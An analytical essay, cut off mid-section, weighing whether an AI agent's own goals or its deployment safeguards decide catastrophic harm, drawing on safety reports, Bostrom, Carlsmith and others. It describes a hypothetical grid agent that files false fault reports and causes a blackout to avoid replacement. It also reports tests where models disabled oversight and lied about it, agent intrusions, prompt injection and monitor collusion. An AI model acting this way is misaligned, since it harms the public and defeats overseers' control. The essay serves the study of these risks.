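# Whether an AI agent's own goals or its deployers' safeguards determine catastrophic harm

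## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and permissions that let it take many steps on its own to complete a task. Agents write software, deal with customers and probe computer networks for weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, lists finance, energy management and scientific research among the settings where their reliability may matter most. People disagree about what would determine whether such an agent causes a catastrophe. Some point to the agent's goals, and others to where people deploy it, what they let it access and which safeguards are running. The question became less hypothetical in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and misconfigured tests let Anthropic's models reach real systems.

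Suppose a regional power company uses an agent to schedule maintenance and balance the load on its grid. The agent can open and close circuit breakers. One winter evening it opens the breakers at six substations, and 300,000 homes lose power for two days.

In one version of the story, the company was about to replace the agent with a newer model. The agent planned in its written reasoning to cause an emergency so that the engineers would postpone the change, and then did so. It had already tried to delay the replacement by filing false fault reports. It had no more access than a human dispatcher. In another version, the company asked the agent to rehearse an emergency plan on a simulator, which a contractor had connected to the live grid by mistake. The agent opened breakers that every label described as simulated. No rule limited how many it could open at once, and it didn't need a human's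 approval to open them.

A different model with the same access would probably not have staged an emergency to avoid being replaced, so the agent's goal seems decisive in that version. Its permissions seem decisive in the version with the mislabelled simulator, where almost any model would have caused the blackout. But even the scheming agent could succeed only with access to working breakers and nobody to stop it.

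### Who and what is involved

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, which in the blackout is the power company. One organisation can be both, since AI companies run their own models internally and in tests.

The assigned goal is the task someone gave the agent. An agent's own goal is an outcome it pursues although nobody assigned it, usually as a by-product of training. In the safety report's example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Nobody had asked the agent to go there, but doing so had earned full reward throughout training.

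Some harmful aims fit neither description neatly. An assigned goal can be a poor stand-in for what the deployer wants. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people who run them, describes a customer-retention agent told to reduce churn, the rate at which customers leave. Such an agent might hit its target by making it very hard to cancel. Attackers can also supply a goal. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or database, and the agent reads and follows it, for instance by sending private data to the attacker. The paper classes the churn case as an agent-side failure and the injection as an environment-side one.

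A propensity is how likely a model is to act in a certain way under given conditions. The definition includes the conditions because a model may behave well in a chat window and badly when it has a password and a deadline. A misaligned model acts, or is disposed to act, against what its developer or user intends.

A safeguard is any measure outside the model's own dispositions that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as isolation from other systems, limits on access, filters, monitoring, or a way to shut the agent down. The safety report uses "technical safeguards" more broadly, to include training methods that make a model safer. Under that definition, good goals are one more safeguard, and the dispute nearly disappears. The narrower definition separates what a developer builds into a model from what a deployer builds around it.

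Thresholds for a catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne use the word only for cases in which AI systems kill millions of people or more. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A long winter blackout could pass that threshold, but the act also requires that the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The blackout caused by the mislabelled simulator would probably fail that test however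 many people died, while the staged blackout might well meet it. A definition that does not prejudge the dispute has to go by the damage alone. The act also defines "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to third parties, so a company that tests its own agent has not deployed it under the act.

### Degrees of trying

Much of the disagreement about goals concerns several cases that fall between an agent that makes mistakes and one that wants people hurt.

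An honest mistake is harm that the agent causes while doing its assigned task, with nothing in the situation to warn it. The safety report records one such case, a privacy breach in which an agent sent a user's private image to a third-party tool. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and degrades it for everyone else.

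Recklessness means continuing a task despite signs that it may cause harm. Anthropic's models did this in 2026 tests when they discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

An agent knowingly uses harm as a means when damage or deception is a step in its plan. The safety report describes one set of laboratory tests in which experimenters gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Because the goal was assigned and the wording encouraged extreme measures, the tests are better evidence of what models will do under pressure than of what they pursue unprompted.

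Harm sought as an end is hard to illustrate from real systems. A person can give an agent that goal, but then the malice is the person's. The safety report's nearest example of an agent arriving at the goal alone is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and "ruin" them. Nobody had intended such output, but threatening text alone is weak evidence of a settled aim. The case for worrying about agents' goals does not depend on agents seeking harm as an end. The agent that staged the blackout did so because it was useful, not out of ill will toward the customers.

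Criminal law grades fault along similar lines. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US state legislatures, recognises four states of mind. A person causes a result purposely if they consciously aim to cause it, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. A person acts recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they fail to perceive such a risk when they should have. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. These states of mind are listed from most to least culpable (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*), and they affect which crime a person has committed. Under the Code's homicide article, which Open Casebook also reprints, a killing is generally murder if the killer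 acted purposely or knowingly, while a negligent killing is a lesser offence.

The legal grades and the degrees of trying do not match one for one. Harm as a means and harm as an end both count as purpose, provided that the actor set out to bring about the harm itself. Knowledge covers side effects that the actor foresees as practically certain and accepts, as when an agent cuts a power line to meet a cost target after noting that a hospital depends on it. Honest mistakes are either negligent or blameless. The code's rule on mistakes of fact bears directly on agents in test environments. Such a mistake is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires, so a dispatcher who sincerely took the grid for a simulator would not have blacked out the city purposely or knowingly. But a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they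 actually believe otherwise, so a dispatcher who thought "this is probably the real grid" and carried on would have a poor defence.

All this is an analogy. An AI agent cannot be guilty of anything under the code, which applies to natural persons and, where relevant, to corporations and associations, and defines an act as a bodily movement. Intent is also hard to prove. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which proposes ways to judge after an incident whether an agent did harm intentionally, negligently or accidentally, claims only that an agent "shows evidence of intending something", because a random agent might do the same by chance. Its measures are therefore quantitative. In the blackout, the agent's choice to cut off the city would be informative if it had thirty ways to balance the load, but an investigator could learn very little from it if only one command was available.

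*Operational Agency* (2026) instead uses a system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for a guilty mind, to trace fault back to the people who set its goals. A reward function that someone designed to get round copyright protection would be direct evidence of specific intent. A broad instruction to maximise user engagement whatever the consequences, which foreseeably produces harmful content, would point to recklessness or negligence.

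### From disposition to damage

An AI agent's harmful disposition can cause a catastrophe, such as a city-wide blackout, only if it leads to an attempt, the attempt gets past the safeguards, the result damages something that matters, and the people responsible fail to repair the damage in time.

| Link | In the staged blackout | Who gives it most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Training left the model inclined to resist replacement | Those who think goals decide |
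| Attempt | The agent finds that it can open the breakers, and opens them | Both: the inclination comes from the model, the opening from the deployer |
| Failed safeguard | No cap, alarm or second approval stops the command | Those who think deployment decides |
| Damage | Homes and hospitals depend on the six substations | Those who think deployment decides |
| Failed recovery | Crews need two days to restore supply | Those who think deployment decides |

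People who stress goals start at the top of the chain because an agent set on an outcome may look for another route when the deployer closes one, as the agent in the story did when it moved from false fault reports to breakers. If a safeguard fails under that kind of search, the agent's disposition is part of the cause. People who stress deployment answer that an honest mistake enters the chain at the second link, without a bad disposition, and that the links below it are the same whatever the agent's goals.

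The safety report defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In its account, both the agent's goals and its deployers' safeguards can matter, because loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The report divides the environment into criticality (how important the connected systems are), access (the channels through which the agent can affect the world) and permissions (what it has authority to do). Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) builds a policy framework on a similar division. In the table, access and permissions mostly govern the attempt and the safeguard, while criticality governs the damage. The three conditions do not apply to every catastrophe. An agent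 could cause a blackout by mistake, without any harmful propensity, and the report treats such ordinary reliability failures separately.

### An older version of the split

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the problem in much the same way in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Motivation selection method*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, motivation selection influences what an AI wants to do, and capability control restricts what it can do. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* lists four kinds of capability control: boxing (minimising the AI's contact with the outside world), stunting (limiting its abilities or information), tripwires (tests, unknown to the AI, that lead to a shutdown if it crosses a line) and incentives to cooperate. Motivation selection, the subject of *Superintelligence 14*, includes writing values in directly, confining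 the AI's goals to a small part of the world, specifying a process for working out the right values, and starting from a mind whose motives are already good. Bostrom asked which set of methods suits a given situation rather than which is best overall, but he considered capability control a short-term measure and thought people would eventually have to select the AI's motives. The summary's notes suggest one reason, which is that boxing and stunting may only stall a superintelligence until an unconstrained system built by someone less careful overtakes it. Bostrom was writing about machines far more capable than any person, and for an agent in a control room this winter, the short term may matter most.

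### What exactly is in dispute

In its strong form, the dispute is about which factor decides the outcome. The strong claim for goals is that an agent with a harmful goal will eventually get past any safeguards that leave it useful, and that an agent with good goals will not cause a catastrophe whatever its access. The strong claim for deployment is that tight enough permissions make any goal harmless, and that loose ones will eventually lead to disaster with any model. The mislabelled simulator is a counterexample to the second part of the claim for goals, since the agent there meant well. The difficulty for the deployment claim is that permissions tight enough to make a dispatching agent safe, such as barring it from operating any breakers, also stop it from doing its job. Once it can operate some breakers, its goals start to matter again.

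The practical form of the question is which factor is the better place to intervene, given that both contribute. The answer may depend on who is asking. A power company cannot retrain a model it rents, but it can require a second signature before more than one substation is shut off. The developer can change the model but will never see most of the control rooms where it is used.

It also depends on unsettled facts. The safety report traces expert disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how they will be deployed. Some of the experts who find catastrophe implausible think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, and others trust monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat good goals and reliable oversight as separate ways for humanity to survive very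 powerful AI. They argue that oversight would have to become more reliable without limit as the systems grew more powerful, and that good goals are in doubt because humans and AI systems would compete for scarce resources and because humans plan to control the systems. If they are right about control, the two kinds of intervention can conflict, because some of the measures that restrain an agent would also give it a reason to resist.

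## The case that the agent's goals decide

People who think that an agent's goals decide the outcome mostly have in mind agents more capable than today's. They argue that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep running and to gain power. Such an agent looks for gaps in its safeguards, whereas an accident gets through one only by chance. More capable agents search better, so a safeguard that works now may fail against a later model. They conclude that, in the long run, people are safe only if the agent doesn't aim at anything that would harm them.

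Bostrom gave the argument its philosophical basis. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) expanded it into six premises. The first two are that by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful agents, and that developers will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity, and that this disempowerment will be a catastrophe. Deployment is already part of this version, since somebody has to put the misaligned agent to work.

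According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their book that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if they build it.

### Why many goals make power useful

Bostrom (2012) defended two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (an outcome the agent wants for its own sake). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a system could be brilliant and care only about calculating the digits of pi. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. But if it is true, nobody can assume that an agent will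 be kind because it is intelligent.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent with a goal for next year can usually do more to achieve it if it is still running then, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. Modest goals don't always remove these incentives. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips makes them and then keeps gathering resources to recheck its count repeatedly, because nothing it cares about gives it a reason to stop.

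Bostrom also qualifies the thesis. An agent with no easy way to acquire resources may decide they aren't worth the effort, and rivals of similar strength complicate that decision. The thesis is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious opposition. Such an agent might serve human welfare while that was the best way to achieve its goal, but its behaviour would take what he calls a "sinister turn" once destroying humanity became a better way. People who accept this argument are therefore not much reassured when an agent behaves well while safeguards constrain it.

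Other researchers have tried to prove a version of the thesis. Alexander Turner and colleagues published an influential result in 2021, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out and then criticises. They model a small world as a set of states, each of which pays the agent a reward. The agent's power in a state s depends on how much reward it could collect from there:

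Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward the best plan starting in s would earn, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. E is the average over the rewards the states might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

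In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while each room has several states to move between. Suppose the reward is 3 for shutdown, 2 for the best states on the left and 1 for the best states on the right. This agent shuts itself down. If the rewards for shutdown and one of the best states on the right are swapped, a reasonably patient agent goes right instead. Turner and colleagues consider every such reshuffling of the rewards and show that entering a room is the best choice at least as often as shutting down, because the rooms offer more options. They conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

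Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so we can learn little about what it will do from the reshuffled versions. He also proposes a variant in which a large closed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, replaces the single shutdown state. By the same counting, most agents would now choose to go there and stay. If they would, developers have an easy fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that counting sheep forever is much like being off, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. This is a serious problem for the theorem as a forecast, but it does less damage to Bostrom's informal point that an agent with an unfinished goal usually does worse when someone turns it off, because that point doesn't rely on counting states.

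### From useful to catastrophic

Power can be useful to an agent that never pursues it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Bostrom's reasoning supports the first claim, but the catastrophe requires the third.

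Misalignment alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. In Thorstad's example, an agent that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. A dangerous agent cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or wants something else enough to outweigh that concern.

Yudkowsky and Soares think training will produce such agents because developers can't choose what an AI ends up wanting. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compares training with evolution. Human ancestors enjoyed sugar and fat, which led them to eat well in their environment, but their descendants invented Oreos. In the same way, whatever makes a model helpful in training may make it do something else once it has better technology and more options. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the book's online supplement, gives the example of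 Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. After Grok was told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations.

Carlsmith replies to the comparison with evolution in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He notes that evolution could not have made early humans care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. But language models learn concepts like honesty and helpfulness from human text early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what the models want. He also complains that people worried about alignment often count each mishap as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy.

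In a standard example of AI catastrophe, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and asked whether it would induce the tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such an instruction. It is much weaker evidence about how an agent acts with tools and a deadline, and a model can understand a value without being motivated by it.

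### Carlsmith's conditions

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) tries to say when an agent with a reason to seek power would actually seek it. He thinks his 2021 report was too vague about this.

Some of the conditions concern agency. The agent must make plans, act on them, and stick to them long enough to carry them out. It must also understand its situation well enough that ways of gaining power are among the options it considers. Others concern motivation. The agent must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

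Finally, going rogue has to look better to the agent than its best alternative. Carlsmith breaks this comparison into parts. In the staged blackout, they are the agent's ambition (how much it wants the extra time in service), its satisfaction (how acceptable it finds the replacement), its inhibition (how reluctant it is to do what the plan requires, such as deceiving the engineers and cutting off homes), and its failure aversion (how much it minds trying and getting caught). The odds of success matter too. An alarm on the breakers would lower them, which Carlsmith calls option control, while training the agent to be averse to deception would be motivation control. He thinks the debate has focused too much on extreme forms of each, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or restrictions that would hold against any motive. Societies use both kinds of control to keep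 crime down, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

The older argument, as made by Bostrom and others, often assumed a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take over the world. If takeover is easy, the agent needn't fear failure. If it also has many routes, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. Even a slight preference for having power would then be enough to make it try. Without that advantage, the agent's other motives and the obstacles in its way can determine whether it tries. Carlsmith expects the conditions on agency and motivation to be met, or nearly met, by default. He is less sure about the incentives, though he finds it disturbingly plausible that very fast progress could give one system such an advantage.

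### How a search differs from an accident

Suppose there are a hundred ways to black out the city from the control room, and the power company has blocked ninety-nine. An agent that tries one of them at random by mistake has a one in a hundred chance of causing a blackout. An agent that wants a blackout only has to find the one way the company missed, and if nobody notices its failed attempts, it can keep trying. A safeguard's record against accidents is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop an agent that is looking for a way through.

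Safeguard designers also have to guard against plans they might never think of. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to pursue predictable intermediate aims by unpredictable means, perhaps including physical phenomena that nobody has discovered. A related worry, the "nearest unblocked strategy", applies to rules inside the agent as well. An agent trained to have a firm rule against lying may find a way to mislead people that doesn't count as lying by its own definition. Carlsmith suspects this problem is more tractable than it sounds if developers can reliably instil several such aversions at once, including to manipulation, hacking and anything the agent's overseers wouldn't approve of.

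The contrast between accident and search is imperfect, because an agent can search without having a goal of its own. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) places the greater danger in obedient systems, which pursue a badly specified instruction and try to get past whatever obstructs it. An agent told to maximise profits might decide that escaping regulatory oversight would help. The commentary also argues that circuit breakers in financial markets catch unusual trading by simple algorithms, but that an agent could learn to avoid triggering them. Its real cases are less convincing as evidence about agents. They include a sudden market crash set off by high-frequency trading programs and YouTube's recommendation of divisive videos, and neither involved a system that planned its way past a safeguard.

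Harm done by obedient agents counts against the narrow view that only an agent's own goals matter. An agent that reduces churn by making it hard for customers to cancel has no secret agenda, and making it more obedient would not help. This case fits more easily into a broader view, on which what matters is everything the agent tries to do and refuses to do, whoever supplied the aim. If a company wants an agent to make money without breaking the law, as Carlsmith puts it, the agent has to be motivated by both parts of the instruction. On this view, good aims include limits that the person giving the orders forgot to mention.

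### Capability, and whether safeguards buy time

An agent with a harmful goal can do little without the means to pursue it. In April 2023, an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an agent that ran on OpenAI's models through the open-source program Auto-GPT, and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons on the web, tried to recruit another AI agent, which declined, and posted threats on Twitter. No one came to harm, because ChaosGPT had neither the skill nor the access to carry out its goal.

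ChaosGPT shows that a harmful goal is not sufficient for catastrophe, but it is weak evidence of what a more capable agent with such a goal would do. Three years after ChaosGPT, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The argument from goals is that as agents become more capable, fewer of the obstacles that stopped ChaosGPT remain.

Defences can improve too. Carlsmith points out that slightly weaker AI systems would already exist when the first superintelligent agent arrived, and developers could use them to strengthen cybersecurity, test monitoring and watch the new model. Rival companies' systems would also limit the agent's lead. Whether safeguards fall behind therefore depends on how fast defence improves relative to attack, not just on whether agents become more capable. But a monitoring model that recognises a dangerous plan could collude with the agent and approve it.

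Reading an agent's thoughts might reveal a dangerous search before the agent acts on it. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people are currently bad at reading AI thoughts. They also doubt that companies would respond well to what they found. They imagine an early model that openly predicts it will eventually betray its operators. The company blames alarmist training data and trains the model to stop saying so, and repeated corrections teach it to deceive. Noticing that a model is proposing flawed plans doesn't give the developer a way to make it stop.

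Carlsmith and the MIRI authors disagree mainly about what imperfect safeguards are for. Carlsmith, who wrote shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, hopes to use AI systems of intermediate ability, with a mix of restrictions and reasonably good motives, to do the research that would make their successors safe. He thinks these systems need to follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, but don't need values good enough to run the world. Even an AI with flawless long-term values might take over, because power would help it do good, so he bases safety more on an agent's refusal to take certain actions than on the outcomes it wants. He still finds it alarming that people might have to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to refuse.

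Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan to have AI solve alignment fails because an AI able to do so could already deceive its users, and human researchers couldn't tell its correct proposals from mistakes or traps. They also think the first serious failure could kill everyone, so researchers relying on safeguards that mostly work wouldn't get the usual chance to learn from mistakes. Adler notes in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they do want humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades, once people know how to direct its goals.

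In an online discussion of *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, one critic estimated that a three-year window with roughly human-level AI, before anything clearly superintelligent, would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. A defender of MIRI's approach thought nobody could predict the shape of such a window well enough to rely on it. Another participant compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However long people spend with the harmless baby, their methods have to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down. Even if two dozen things change as the dragon grows and people spot or foresee most of them, the ones they miss may be fatal.

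The critic replied that every test differs somewhat from the real thing, yet a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The differences matter only if they would make the methods fail, and the danger of the adult dragon doesn't show that they would. The critic did grant that the analogy fits if the AI is already working against its overseers, since it might then behave well because it couldn't yet win. Given that concession, the value of extra time depends heavily on whether models have, or are likely to acquire, aims that persist from one situation to the next.

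### Whether today's models have stable goals

Some critics think it is misleading to talk about an AI's goals at all. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the word "goal" covers two very different things. He thinks most stories of AI domination assume, without saying so, that AI systems have goals in the sense that evolved creatures do, as fixed drives that persist in every context and belong to a coherent self. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) treats stories about AI with a will to survive as more revealing about people than about language models.

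Bostrom anticipated part of this. He warns against attributing human passions to machines, and dislikes the term "AI drives" because it suggests such passions. He observes that most people have no drive to file a tax return, but file one to avoid trouble. An agent could resist shutdown for a similar reason, without any drive to survive. But this answer still requires an agent that keeps an aim long enough to make planning worthwhile, and how far current models do so is an open question.

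In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google without a task. Each had three runs of ten cycles, with persistent memory, a way to message the operator, and a prompt that included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want." The models had clear habits. GPT-5 and o3 gave themselves projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent designed an algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote code for it and found bugs by reasoning through the code without running it. Claude Opus 4.1 explored philosophical questions about its own nature in all three of its runs. Only Grok 4 showed a different pattern each time. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session ended.

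The consistency suggests that models have stable tendencies, though these are weaker than stable goals. The absence of power-seeking is mildly reassuring, but the instrumental argument gives little reason to expect it here. An agent with nothing in particular to achieve gains little from more resources, and these agents faced no threat of replacement. They also had few ways to misbehave, since they couldn't act on anything outside the experiment. The prompt described them as built for "continuous exploration", which may have encouraged the projects and the philosophising.

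When models seek power in tests, they mostly do so for reasons people can recognise. Carlsmith reviews cases in which models deceived people, resisted shutdown or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. He finds that they were mostly pursuing helpfulness, harmlessness or the task at hand, or possibly valued survival or power for its own sake. He had not seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. These cases support the claim that power is useful for ordinary goals more than they support Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of a tangle of alien desires.

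Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models' failures resemble the pursuit of a coherent aim. They ran models on the same tasks repeatedly and divided the errors into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which doesn't. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias, like a marksman whose shots all land to the left of the target. Incoherence, which they define as the share of error that comes from variance, rose the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were sometimes more coherent than smaller ones and sometimes less, depending on the task. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

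If that holds, it weakens the argument from search, because an agent that fails erratically doesn't keep testing the same safeguard, and safeguards built for accidents should work better against it. But incoherence measures the share of errors that are inconsistent, so it can rise even while a capable model's consistent errors are still common enough to matter. The tasks are also weak evidence about rare situations in which an agent has a great deal to gain, such as when it is about to be replaced. An agent whose failures were mostly erratic could still have pursued a goal consistently in the failure that blacked out the city.

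## The case that deployment conditions decide

People who think that deployment decides the outcome hold at least three views, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a model is safe depends on how people use it. Safety engineers argue that accidents happen when a whole system fails to keep its parts within safe limits, and that the model is only one of those parts. Apollo Research argues, more practically, that nobody understands models' capabilities and propensities well enough to base rules on them, but that a deployer can take away an agent's password today.

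### The same output, harmless or harmful

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use phishing as an example. A phishing email might warn an employee about a deadline and ask them to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model writing the email never sees. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, developers would therefore have to stop it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help a disinformation campaign by summarising real news, because the campaign could add the misleading context itself.

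Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong at the places attackers target. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, for example, catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some value in training models to refuse requests, and they make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

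Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes supplying some of the missing context by verifying users, so that only verified users get answers that could serve both harmless and harmful ends. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position, since the check happens outside the model. They are more wary of letting a model read enough of someone's personal data to judge that person's intentions, because attackers could then steal the data.

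In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to their essay, Cullen O'Keefe agrees that many safety measures belong in the wider system or the deployment context. But he thinks others belong in the model, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful.

Biology offers some support for O'Keefe. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. A year later, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which cites that statement, describes a defence inside the model. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less to reveal even if someone tampers with it later. Unlike an email scanner,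 this protection stays with the model wherever it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that filtering works best for knowledge that has few harmless uses, and so would extend their own exception.

OpenAI used both training and monitoring for agents that work on long tasks. Its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user.

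The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. The model in the phishing example lacks context because an attacker hides the rest of the plan from it, but the agent that staged the blackout knew the whole plan because it had made it. So the argument from missing context does little to answer people who worry about agents' own goals. Narayanan and Kapoor offered a different argument for that case a year later.

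### From capability to power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a causal chain in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing. They say people who worry about superintelligence concentrate on giving powerful systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead break the chain earlier, by keeping capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. An agent might be able to run an electricity grid better than any engineer, but it normally has no power over the grid until someone connects the agent to it.

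Many of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from older fields. The principle of least privilege, from cybersecurity, gives each user or program only the access its task requires. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and automatic cut-offs stop it when it crosses a set limit. Designers can also make actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI system oversee a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a human to approve every action, because they expect that the human would start approving actions without checking them, or that the company would lose out to a less careful competitor.

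They also think that the normal process of adopting technology weeds out dangerous agents. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

An agent that behaves well only until it has enough power would pass these early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals, and that progress in AI also improves the detection of deception. Their argument relies on a prediction that detection will improve faster than deception, which is one of the main points on which Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with them. A more mundane problem is that a company that has come to trust its agent over two years may give the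 same passwords to the model that replaces it, although the new model hasn't earned that trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They still want defences against it, and expect many defences against human attackers to help. A limit on how many circuit breakers can open at once works the same way whether the command comes from a hacker, a confused agent or a scheming one.

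### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a way of analysing accidents as failures to enforce the limits that keep a system safe. These failures can happen even if every component does exactly what its designers intended, so the analysis doesn't start by looking for a broken part. A LessWrong review of her book *Engineering a Safer World* recommends the approach for AI because many people find loss of control intuitive in the abstract but hard to analyse.

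Leveson's approach treats safety as a problem of control. As *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains, a controller acts on a process through actuators and observes it through sensors. The controller may also have an internal picture of the process, which can be wrong. An analyst using Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), first identifies unacceptable losses and the conditions that could lead to them, then maps out who controls what and looks for commands that could be unsafe. A command can be unsafe because a controller gives it when it shouldn't, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or stops it at the wrong moment. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe command.

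Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they modelled on developers' public documents. Their model has three controllers: a safety team that oversees the work and can shut the agent down, an engineer who gives the agent tasks, and the agent itself, which changes the company's code. Information about the code and the agent's behaviour flows back to the people.

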